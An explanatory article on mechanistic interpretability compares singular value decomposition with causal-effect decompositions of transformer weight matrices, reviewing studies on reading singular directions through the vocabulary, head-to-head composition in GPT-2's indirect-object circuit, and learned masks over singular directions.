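# Splitting neural network weight matrices into parts: singular value decomposition versus decomposition by causal effect

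## What it means to split a weight matrix into parts

A neural network stores what it has learned in weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from these numbers which computations a trained network performs. Even in a small language model, a single matrix holds hundreds of thousands of weights and is used in many unrelated tasks, so researchers usually break it into simpler parts and study those.

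A matrix can be split exactly into simple parts in infinitely many ways, and the weights alone give no reason to prefer one. Anyone interpreting the network therefore needs a rule for choosing. One rule is to use singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorisation from linear algebra that depends only on the matrix. The other is to choose parts based on how the rest of the network uses the matrix's output, and specifically on which parts could be removed for a given input without changing the network's answer.

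### The matrices of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token by an activation vector, a list of numbers that varies with the input. The weights stay fixed after training. A weight matrix W takes an activation vector x and returns the vector Wx, each entry of which is a weighted sum of the entries of x. This operation is linear, meaning that the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. The network's nonlinear steps come between the matrices.

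At each token position, the network keeps a running sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding the result of another matrix multiplication. Later layers receive only this sum, so the effect of what a matrix writes depends on which later matrices read it.

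Layers alternate between two kinds. In one kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, an up matrix maps the stream to a longer vector whose entries are called neurons. A nonlinear function then acts on each neuron separately, and a down matrix maps the result back to the stream. The simplest such nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron can be entirely off.

An attention layer moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each with four matrices. The query matrix W_Q maps the stream at one position to a short vector, the key matrix W_K does the same at another position, and the dot product of the two vectors is a score for how much the first position should attend to the second. A function called softmax turns a position's scores into proportions. The value matrix W_V maps the stream at the attended positions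 to short vectors, the head mixes these vectors in those proportions, and the output matrix W_O maps the mixture back to the stream.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, split a small language model into parts. The model has four blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer, and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and each attention layer has six heads, each with vectors of 128 numbers. Stacking the heads in each layer gives six matrices per block, or 24 in all.

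The four matrices of a head act in pairs, and Elhage and colleagues multiply each pair out. The query-key (QK) matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where a head attends. The output-value (OV) matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head writes once it attends there. These products are large and would be inefficient for running a network, but they let us examine the head's two jobs separately. However, the Goodfire model and many others encode position by rotating queries and keys. This places a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so the head has a slightly different QK matrix for every distance between two tokens.

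### Rank and rank-one parts

The simplest piece of a matrix is a rank-one matrix, the outer product uvᵀ of two vectors. It maps an input x to u(vᵀx), which is u scaled by the dot product of v and x. The vector v is the part's read direction and u is its write direction. An input perpendicular to v produces zero. Someone interpreting a network might hope to find, for example, a part whose read direction matches plural nouns and whose write direction raises the probability of plural verbs.

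Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and its rank is the smallest number of them that add up to it. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (Rabanser, Shchur and Günnemann, 2017) defines rank this way for arrays of any number of dimensions. A matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns has rank at most 768. A head's OV matrix in the Goodfire model has 768 rows and 768 columns, but its rank is at most 128 because its input passes through a vector of 128 numbers. The head can therefore read from and write to only a small part of the stream.

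A decomposition can also be overcomplete, meaning it uses more terms than the matrix's rank. The extra terms aren't needed to store the matrix, but they may help describe how a network represents features. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. They infer that networks use superposition, which means they represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, with a little interference between features as a result.

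The smallest worked case is a toy network that squeezes five input features into two dimensions and then tries to restore them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses it as a test with a known answer. The network's first weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and its rank is two. Each column is the direction in which the matrix writes one feature, and the five columns all point in different directions in the plane. Two rank-one matrices are enough to rebuild the weight matrix, but someone who knew how the network worked would want to list five parts, one per column.

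Ablating a part means removing some or all of it and then running the network. In practice, you multiply the part by a number between 0 and 1 and leave the rest of the matrix unchanged. In the same network, an input that contains only the third feature multiplies the other four columns by zero, so ablating all four doesn't change the output.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes two ways a piece of a matrix can be idle on an input. In the first, the activations are perpendicular to the piece's input directions, so its output is zero. In the second, the piece's output is not zero, but a later ReLU neuron stays off regardless, so the output has no further effect. The matrix and its input are enough to detect the first kind, but detecting the second requires looking at the rest of the network. Much of the disagreement between the two rules comes from how much the second kind should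 count.

### Why the weights do not single out the parts

Suppose a matrix W of rank r is the sum of r rank-one parts. Put their write directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and their read directions as the columns of a matrix V, so that W = UVᵀ. Now take any invertible matrix A with r rows and r columns. Since A times its inverse is the identity,

W = UVᵀ = (UA)(A⁻¹Vᵀ).

The columns of UA are a new set of write directions, and the rows of A⁻¹Vᵀ are the matching read directions. W is unchanged, so we cannot tell the two descriptions apart from the network's behaviour. The parts stay the same if A only reorders them or rescales their write and read directions by inverse factors, such as doubling one and halving the other. Any other choice of A gives different parts. Apart from rescaling, the choice of A leaves r² − r numbers free, which is 589,056 for a matrix of rank 768. Allowing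 more parts than the rank adds further freedom.

Rabanser and colleagues call this the rotation problem and illustrate it with the work of the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 supposed that two hidden abilities lay behind people's test scores. In their retelling, he wanted to factor a table of students' test scores into one table of each student's abilities and another of each test's demands. Even if the two-factor hypothesis is right, the scores don't determine the factors, because any invertible mixture of the two abilities, with the demands adjusted to match, reproduces the same scores. Factoring a weight matrix has the same problem. To get a unique answer, one has to add a further constraint, and they give the orthogonality that SVD imposes as an example.

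An attention head's OV matrix, W_OV, is already the product W_O W_V, but this factorisation isn't unique. Replacing W_O with W_O A and W_V with A⁻¹W_V would leave every output unchanged. The 128 coordinates between W_V and W_O are therefore an accident of training, and splitting W_OV along them would mean little. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream also has no "privileged basis", since one could rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

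Neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and so fixes the axes. One could split an MLP's up matrix into its 3,072 rows, one rank-one part per neuron, and the result would be exact, but exactness is not enough to judge a decomposition by. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, grant that a neuron-by-neuron account is perfectly accurate, but reject it because it is longer than necessary and because its units are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron takes part in several unrelated computations.

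The two-by-two identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), returns every input unchanged, and it can be split into two parts in infinitely many ways. In the obvious split, one part keeps only the input's horizontal component and the other keeps only its vertical component. An equally valid split uses the two diagonals. The part for the rising diagonal has rows (½, ½) and (½, ½), the part for the falling diagonal has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and they sum to the identity. The parts for any other pair of perpendicular axes also sum to the identity.

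The directions don't have to be perpendicular. A part with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) and a part with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1) also sum to the identity, though each part reads one direction and writes a different one. There can also be more than two parts. If three parts each read and write one of three axes at 120 degrees to one another, with unit strength, two thirds of their sum is again the identity.

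### Two rules for choosing

The first rule, SVD, uses the geometry of the matrix. It requires the read directions to be mutually perpendicular, and the write directions too. It ranks the resulting parts, the singular directions of W, by how strongly each one stretches its input.

The second method splits the matrix according to how its parts affect the network's output. It learns a set of rank-one parts, called subcomponents, such that the network needs only a few of them on any given input and gives nearly the same output when the others are ablated.

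Neither rule determines the axes for the identity matrix. SVD is unique, up to signs, only when the strengths of the parts all differ. *σ-PCA* (2023) explains in its review of SVD that when several strengths are equal, any rotation of the corresponding vectors is equally valid. This applies to the two-by-two identity because both its strengths equal 1.

An experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues illustrates the second rule. They inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the five-feature toy network and decomposed it with their 2025 method, giving the method more subcomponents than it could use. Two subcomponents summed to the identity and the rest shrank to almost nothing. In theory the network should need both on almost every input. If so, it makes sense to treat the pair as one two-dimensional part, and the angle of the axes inside it has no significance. The paper makes this point explicitly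 about the down matrix of a different toy network, whose 50 subcomponents are active together and "need not align with any particular basis". It seems fairer to say that there were no meaningful axes to find than that the method failed to find them.

The two rules give different numbers of parts for the first matrix of that same toy network, which has two rows and five columns. SVD never returns more parts than the matrix's rank, which is at most two here. The removal rule returned five parts, one for each feature.

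In a footnote to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire compare their method to SVD, with two exceptions. Their method splits a matrix into more subcomponents than its rank, and it looks for pieces of the matrix that have similar causal effects downstream, "thereby taking downstream nonlinearities into account". A method could differ from SVD in either way without the other, so each difference needs its own evidence.

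Another footnote in the same paper calls a subcomponent's read direction its "right singular vector", which can mislead. The phrase is correct in a narrow sense, because a subcomponent is a rank-one matrix and so has an SVD of its own, with a single nonzero strength. The right singular vector of that SVD is the read direction scaled to length one. But it is generally not a singular vector of W. The singular directions of W are perpendicular to one another and number no more than its rank, whereas the subcomponents of W can overlap and can outnumber its rank.

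## Splitting a matrix by its weights alone, with singular value decomposition

SVD writes a matrix W of rank r as a sum of r terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term is one singular direction, with a read direction vᵢ and a write direction uᵢ, both vectors of length one. The singular value σᵢ is a positive number that gives the term's strength, and by convention the terms are listed from strongest to weakest. The read directions are perpendicular (vᵢ · vⱼ = 0 for any two different terms), and so are the write directions (uᵢ · uⱼ = 0).

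Under these conditions, if the input is vᵢ, every term except the i-th is zero, so Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. An input along one read direction comes out along the matching write direction, stretched by σᵢ. Of all inputs of length one, W stretches v₁ the most. Among those perpendicular to v₁, it stretches v₂ the most, and so on down the list.

Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that keeping only the first k terms of the decomposition gives a matrix at least as close to W as any other matrix of rank k, where distance is the sum of the squared differences between entries. The error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. For a matrix with singular values 3, 2 and 1, the squares add up to 14, so the first term accounts for 9/14 of the total (64%) and the first two for 13/14 (93%).

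If someone has time to study only 20 parts of a matrix of rank 768, the 20 largest singular components are a good choice because no other 20 rank-one parts would rebuild more of it. But a close approximation of the matrix doesn't necessarily preserve the network's behaviour, and small experiments have had mixed results. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that keeping a few leading singular directions per matrix was enough to maintain a small transformer's test accuracy, while random truncations of the same rank were not. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), however, a network performed at chance with truncated matrices that kept about 88% of the sum of squared singular values.

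SVD needs no data, no training and no settings to tune. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable* (2022), Beren Millidge and Sid Black compare it to static analysis in programming, which checks source code without running it. They also caution that weights describe the transformations a network could apply but not what it does with a particular input.

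### When the directions are unstable

The terms are unique unless some singular values are equal, as in the identity matrix, though the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ can always be reversed together. Exactly equal values are rare in trained networks, but nearly equal ones are common enough to matter.

The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular directions along the horizontal and vertical axes. Changing both zeros to 0.01 barely alters the matrix but turns these directions by about 32 degrees. If the first entry were 2 instead of 1.01, the same change would turn them by about half a degree.

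A theorem that Per-Åke Wedin published in 1972 covers the general case. When a matrix changes, the space spanned by its first k directions can turn by at most roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between σₖ and σₖ₊₁. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) uses the theorem to follow such spaces during training, and its proof requires a positive gap. So if five singular values are close together and far from the rest, we can trust the five-dimensional space that their directions span, but not the individual directions.

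A reader raised this problem in a comment on Millidge and Black's post. In the post's chart for one attention head, almost all the singular values seemed to be about 10 or about 0, which would mean the directions were thoroughly mixed together. The reply was that the chart was misleading because the head's OV matrix has rank 64, and the sudden drop after the 64th value had compressed the scale. On a new chart, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and no neighbouring values were close enough to make mixing seem likely. That answers the objection for the strongest directions. Further down the list of 64 values, neighbours can't be very far apart, so the individual directions are probably less reliable.

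### Reading a direction through the vocabulary

A singular direction is two long lists of numbers. To interpret them, researchers use the last step of the language model, which multiplies the final residual stream vector by an unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2, the OpenAI model family that most of this work uses). The multiplication gives every token a score, and a higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

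The residual stream has the same number of dimensions in every layer, so the unembedding matrix can multiply any vector in the stream. The vector to use is the write direction uᵢ for an MLP's down matrix, which writes to the stream, and the read direction vᵢ for the up matrix, which reads from it. A head's OV matrix both reads and writes, so either direction works. Multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for each of the 50,000 tokens, and one looks at the ten or twenty tokens with the highest scores. Since the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, one repeats this with the vector reversed. If most of the tokens on a list share a theme, that theme becomes the direction's label.

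For a write direction, the list shows which tokens the part would make more likely. For a read direction, it shows which tokens' vectors would activate the part. This works for read directions because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score them at the end. In both cases the method ignores the layers in between and the rescaling of the stream before each layer.

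Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this kind of reading to all the weight matrices of a transformer, mainly GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. For an attention head, they multiplied the OV matrix by the vocabulary matrix on both sides, which gives every pair of tokens a score, and read the 50 highest-scoring pairs. Some heads linked words by gender, others by geography or by parts of words. Dar and colleagues chose these heads by hand. Their MLP examples came from the roughly 5% of neurons whose read and write lists overlapped by at least 15% of the top 100 tokens. These selected examples show that readable parts exist, but not how common they are.

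Their comparison of separately trained models is better evidence that the projection picks up something real. They matched layers between copies of BERT, an older language model, trained from different random starting points. After projection onto the vocabulary, layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other copy. Without the projection, the matching looked random.

Dar and colleagues split heads into rank-one parts along the arbitrary coordinates between W_V and W_O, without using SVD. Millidge and Black kept the projection but replaced these parts with singular directions.

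### How many directions people could read

Millidge and Black applied SVD to the OV matrices and to both MLP matrices. One head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and journals, and social media. Another head in the same layer had a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other. Matrices of random numbers produced no such themes.

They report that about 70 to 80% of the top 50 directions are readable in the later layers. To measure readability, they labelled the first 40 directions of every up matrix in GPT-2 medium by hand, a total of 960 directions in about six hours. They counted a direction as readable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected lists that mixed two themes. The readable share rose steadily with depth, and most directions in the first five layers or so were unreadable.

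They then automated the labelling with GPT-3, using one prompt to propose a theme and another to check it. Over the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large, the share labelled readable rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. In the hand labelling, the first direction and many of the weaker ones were usually unreadable, but the share GPT-3 labelled readable stayed flat across all 30. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency and say that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for lists that had none.

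The human labels weren't a firm standard either, as they admit. One worked example in their checking prompt treats a list containing "balloon", "feather", "flying" and "Wings" as having no shared meaning, but another reader might well have labelled it "flight". They also didn't randomly mix the top 50 directions of a trained matrix to see whether the mixtures have less clear themes. Without that control, the comparison with random matrices shows that training put themes into the weights, but not that SVD found the right axes.

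Some directions could not be interpreted. The strongest direction of a matrix typically corresponded only to the most common tokens in the language, or the rarest. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) had already used SVD to interpret image networks, and Brown, who worked on that study, commented under the post that the top direction was systematically less interpretable there too. In one network, it tended to encode a fur or hair texture common to many classes. In the language models, MLP directions past about the hundredth were mostly unreadable, and the QK matrices had no readable directions. Millidge and Black suspect that the QK matrices mostly handle syntax and position, which a list of words can't show.

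A commenter asked what would happen if one deleted every unreadable direction. Millidge and Black hadn't tried it but expected it to damage the network too much. If they are right, the network depends a good deal on directions that this method can't interpret.

They also argued that singular directions are better units than neurons, most of which looked like mixtures of unrelated themes when projected the same way. More recent work makes this less clear. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. A sparse description may not be readable, but this result makes it hard to dismiss neurons as units from their word lists alone.

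### SVD in 2026

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML, 2026), Xue and Andrzejak argue for using SVD in place of trained interpretability tools. They apply it to the MLP matrices of the GPT-2 family and treat each part as a "detector" joined to an "effector". The detector is a singular vector that responds to a pattern in the input, and the effector is the vector it switches on. They then use Subspace Contribution Analysis to estimate each part's direct contribution to a prediction. They report that the method stays faithful to the original weights and finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a sparse autoencoder or a similar substitute.

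SVD is probably faster than the alternatives, since they have to train a network and it doesn't. Its parts are faithful to the weights, but so are those of every exact split, so the evidence that these particular parts matter has to come from the contribution analysis.

An MLP layer also has two large matrices, and SVD treats each one separately. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measured how well the singular directions of the up matrix align with those of the down matrix in GPT-2 medium, on a scale where 1 means no systematic alignment. The average over the 24 layers was 0.96. Of the 1,024 directions, about twenty at each end of the range had higher values, near 5 at one end and 3 at the other. For the great majority, a readable direction in one matrix doesn't lead to a particular readable direction in the other.

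Attention heads avoid that difficulty because W_O and W_V multiply into a single matrix, the OV matrix. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, applied SVD to these matrices in CLIP, a model that compares images and captions by placing them in a shared space. They studied the last four layers of the image half of one CLIP model, with 16 heads per layer and 64 singular directions per head.

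CLIP has no vocabulary matrix, so they compared each write direction with the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces for phrases from ConceptNet, a large public dictionary of concepts. The phrases nearest to each direction formed a coherent list but captured little of the vector. Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method for rebuilding a vector from a few others, captured much more, but its phrases were unrelated. Their own method also adds one phrase at a time, and scores each candidate on how much of the remaining vector it explains and how similar it is to the phrases already chosen. It was nearly as accurate as matching pursuit and kept the lists coherent, according to ratings by a language model, GPT-5-mini. The labels for one direction were shades of red, those for another were winter scenery, and those for a third included "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit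 cards".

Even with 50 phrases per singular vector, no method fully rebuilt every vector. Gentile and colleagues think the missing parts are partly noise, or information that isn't about concepts. CLIP's accuracy at classifying images hardly fell when they replaced the last layer's singular vectors with the rebuilt versions, so the missing parts don't seem to matter much for those tasks.

They also used the labels to edit the model. In the Waterbirds test, a classifier has to identify birds photographed against the wrong background, such as a land bird over water. The researchers set the singular values of background-related directions to zero. They compared the result with deleting the same number of randomly chosen directions, and with TextSpan. TextSpan is an earlier method that labels whole heads from their activations on a large image collection and edits the model by removing whole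 heads.

| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Heads removed using TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The edit clearly works, and the random comparison shows that the choice of directions matters. But removing whole heads produces most of the improvement, and splitting the heads adds 0.9 points overall and 2.6 points for the worst group. Neither comparison tests whether SVD gives better axes inside a head than another split would.

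The other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening directions related to the task and weakening the others raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three classification datasets. Gentile and colleagues also suppressed directions related to nudity and violence so that CLIP would return safe results for unsafe queries. This raised CLIP's score from 29.3 to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9 to 40.4% for image queries, while Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3 and 62.3%. Gentile and colleagues point out that their edited model beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but the unedited model also beats it.

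### From a word list to a function

A readable list shows what a singular direction would promote if an input activated it and no later layer changed the result, but not how often either condition holds. Readable themes can also appear without a neural network. A commenter on the 2022 post pointed to latent semantic analysis, an old document-search technique that applies SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. Its dimensions are often readable too. The themes in a weight matrix might therefore reflect which words often occur together in the training text, and reveal little about how the network processes those words.

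The list also captures only part of the direction. Millidge and Black turned the top tokens of singular vectors back into vectors and compared these with the originals. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.5, so the list misses about three quarters of the vector's squared length.

In one test that did use real inputs, Dar and colleagues ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews, picked out the most active weight vectors in each layer, and checked whether their word lists covered the top words of the layer's output vector. The lists covered more of those words than of the top words of a vector taken at random from elsewhere. So the words have some connection to what the network does, at least for the weight vectors they tested, which weren't singular directions.

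The most direct check on singular vectors comes from a small company's preprint, *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026). Manvi and Tajreen studied Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 26 layers. They cut each matrix into blocks of columns and applied SVD to each block. Then they added the resulting write directions to the residual stream, one at a time, and checked whether the scores of the output tokens changed in the order the vocabulary projection predicted. They measured the agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means the order was exactly right and 0 means there was no relation.

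For MLP directions, the correlation was about 0.91 in the last layer but between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six, where the word lists predicted almost nothing. Attention directions had higher correlations in the early layers, from 0.00 to 0.53, and reached 0.75 in the last layer. Directions in early layers may therefore have clear functions even though they are hard to read. Later layers transform what these directions write, so comparing them with the final vocabulary is a poor way to find their functions.

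How to read early layers is still disputed. Anthropic researchers argued that early layers don't use the same coordinates as the last one, and proposed a corrected projection, the J-Lens. In *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, the plain projection did better than the J-Lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The plain projection may still not be a good way to read early layers in GPT-2.

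Manvi and Tajreen also measured how much of a layer's real output on ordinary text lies along each direction. For the down matrices, the top directions of the whole matrix averaged 1.2 to 1.6% each, against 11 to 17% for the directions from the blocks in most of the layers they list. These averages don't support their conclusion that a single SVD of the whole matrix summarises the output poorly. At the default settings each method supplies 36 directions, and 36 perpendicular directions can't average more than 1/36, or 2.8%. At 1.2 to 1.6% each, the 36 directions from the whole matrix together carry roughly half of what the layer writes, which is a lot for 36 directions out of 2,304. The block scores add up to several hundred percent, which is possible only because those directions overlap, so the total includes the same output many times.

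So the strong directions of a whole matrix are heavily used, at least in this model, but that doesn't show that each one does what its label suggests. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, describes a similar problem with features from a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for a network's MLP layers. Groups of these features activated on similar text and promoted similar tokens, but had different effects on the model's behaviour.

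Millidge and Black began to test the effects of singular directions by deleting them. With a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the fire direction from one head lowered that word's probability much more than deleting other directions did, and deleting the ice direction raised it. But removing one direction rarely changed the text the model produced, which they attributed to other layers doing similar work. They also acknowledged that their method couldn't rule out that the network uses combinations of several singular directions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) went further by treating the singular directions inside heads and MLPs as the units of a circuit.

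## Tests of singular directions inside attention heads

Each attention head has few enough singular directions that a researcher can delete them one at a time and rerun the model to see whether each one affects the output. In GPT-2 small, SVD gives at most 64 directions for a head's QK matrix and 64 for its OV matrix, because each is a product of thin matrices.

Tests are also easier when a head's function is already known. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has occurred before. Four inhibition heads in later layers use this signal to reduce a mover head's attention to the first "John". The mover head copies the name it attends to most, which is now "Mary". These signals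 all pass through the residual stream, so the inhibition heads must write to directions in the stream that the mover head reads.

### How heads pass signals to one another

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for those directions in the weights. They began with the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure how far a later matrix reads what an earlier one writes:

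C(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, and W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix. W₂ is the later head's OV matrix if the signal affects what that head copies. If the signal affects where the later head attends, W₂ is that head's QK matrix, transposed when the signal enters on the query side. The score is zero if W₁ writes only in directions perpendicular to those W₂ reads.

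The score had worked in toy models, but in GPT-2 small it was mostly noise. Pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then split the earlier head into its singular directions and scored each separately, which gave a much clearer signal.

One strongly connected direction can easily have little effect on a head's overall score. For a single direction with write vector u, the singular value cancels and the score becomes ‖W₂u‖ / ‖W₂‖. The square of the whole head's score is the average of its directions' squared scores, weighted by their squared singular values. If one of 64 equally strong directions scored five times as high as each of the others, the head's score would be only about 17% higher than if all 64 scored the same low value.

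In one inhibition head, the third-strongest direction's connection to the mover head scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's directions. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant direction. The duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads through two dominant directions. But no direction stood out when Merullo and colleagues tested a key-side connection between a head that attends to the previous token and one that continues repeated patterns. They examined one example of each kind of connection, so it isn't clear how often the method fails.

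### Deleting and steering the directions

To test whether these directions mattered, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero, split the edited OV matrix back into W_O and W_V, and ran the model on IOI sentences. They measured an inhibition score, the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong one. Deleting the direction with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, though it had little effect in one of the four heads. The drops are modest, but each edit removed only one of 64 directions in one head and left the other inhibition heads intact.

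A second experiment kept only one direction in each inhibition head. When the directions were chosen by composition score, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so four directions retained nearly half of the effect. When the direction with the largest singular value was kept in each head, it fell to 0.04. A direction's singular value is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for a particular task, and someone who studied only the top direction of each head would have missed this mechanism almost entirely.

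The signal encodes position. Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its dominant write direction, so that nothing from the sentence could pass through the head. On 200 IOI sentences, scaling the vector one way made the mover head attend less to the first name, and scaling it the other way made it attend less to the second, regardless of which name was correct. Random heads and directions with other functions didn't have this effect.

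They then tried a harder task, in which a prompt lists several objects and then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. One direction was no longer enough to steer the mover head to every object. In the space formed by the top three inhibition directions, different regions corresponded to different positions in the list, though the regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects. Setting the values along these directions to the region for the correct object raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unedited model's accuracy with four. The experimenters had to know the correct object's position to make this edit, so the result is better evidence of control over the mechanism than of a practical way to fix the model's errors.

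Other results from the composition score were less conclusive. Starting from one known inhibition direction, Merullo and colleagues could pick out much of the IOI circuit from the weights alone, although they judged by eye which heads stood out. The strongest previously unknown connection they found to the mover head came from a head that attends to plausible objects of the current verb. This head gave such nouns about 35% of its attention, compared with 5% for implausible ones. But adding a large multiple of its top write direction to the stream raised the mover head's attention to the expected word only from 9% to 12% on average, and not consistently. A high composition score is useful for deciding where to look, but experiments are still needed to establish function.

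### Choosing directions by their effect

Merullo and colleagues found their directions by comparing weights and relied on an existing account of the circuit. Ahmad and colleagues instead used the model's output to learn which singular directions matter for a task. They considered all the singular directions in GPT-2 small, including those of the MLP matrices.

They first had to deal with biases, the constant vectors that GPT-2 adds after each matrix multiplication. A layer that computes Wx + b isn't quite linear, so SVD of W alone leaves b out. They added a 1 to the front of the input and put b into the matrix as an extra column, so that multiplying the two gives Wx + b exactly. The same method puts the query and key biases into the QK matrix. Including the biases raises the rank of an OV matrix from 64 to 65, and its singular directions can differ somewhat from those of the original matrix.

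Each direction then gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its singular value. For the OV and MLP matrices, the part that the mask removes is replaced by the same direction's response to a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered sentence with a different answer. For the QK matrices, it is simply removed. With the model's own weights frozen, training minimises

KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …)

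The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities p_M are from the original model's probabilities p, and is zero when they are identical. The second term penalises every direction that stays switched on. The method is a hybrid that takes its parts from SVD and chooses which ones to keep by their effect on the output. It learns one set of masks per task and applies it to every prompt in that task.

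Besides IOI, the tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a phrase such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13" so that the second year is later. The approximate counts below follow from the percentages in the paper and the ranks of GPT-2 small's matrices, which have about 37,000 singular directions in total.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full model | Exact match |
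|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% (about 3,200) | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 4.8% (about 1,800) | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% (about 1,200) | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is the strongest, with almost no loss of accuracy, while accuracy on IOI falls by nine points. On the later-year task, exact match (apparently how often the masked model gives the same token as the original) is only 0.33. Exact match is a strict measure here because many years are valid answers, but without an accuracy figure, this result doesn't support the claim that pruning had minimal impact. The 3,200 directions are a small share of the network but still far too many for a person to study one by one.

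Ahmad and colleagues also state that their selection gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping the strongest directions or random ones. They give no figures for this comparison, but the result for the strongest directions would fit what Merullo and colleagues found in the inhibition heads.

One direction in the pronoun task shows that a direction can be easy to interpret yet contribute little to the task. Its top words are "herself", "Her" and "hers", and its singular value of 22.07 is more than twice that of any other gender direction the paper lists, but its mask is almost zero. The direction was about equally active on masculine and feminine prompts (0.755 and 0.774), so it couldn't help to tell them apart. A weaker direction with a similar word list had an average activation of −0.273 on masculine prompts and 0.652 on feminine ones, and its mask was 1.

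The masks show which directions distinguish the original prompt from the corrupted one, so the model may still depend on a direction whose mask is near zero. If a direction responds equally to both prompts, swapping one response for the other changes nothing, even if the direction raises the score of "her" by a constant amount that the model depends on.

To test whether the gender directions affect the predicted pronoun, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations along them with the averages from prompts of the other gender, and added the difference to the final residual stream. This flipped 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". The paper's claim of perfect flipping depends on amplifying the change. At twice its natural size, the change flipped 100% of the "he" predictions and 67% of the "she" predictions, and at five times it flipped all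 of both. So these directions affect the pronoun, but at their normal strength they don't fully account for it, at least on feminine prompts.

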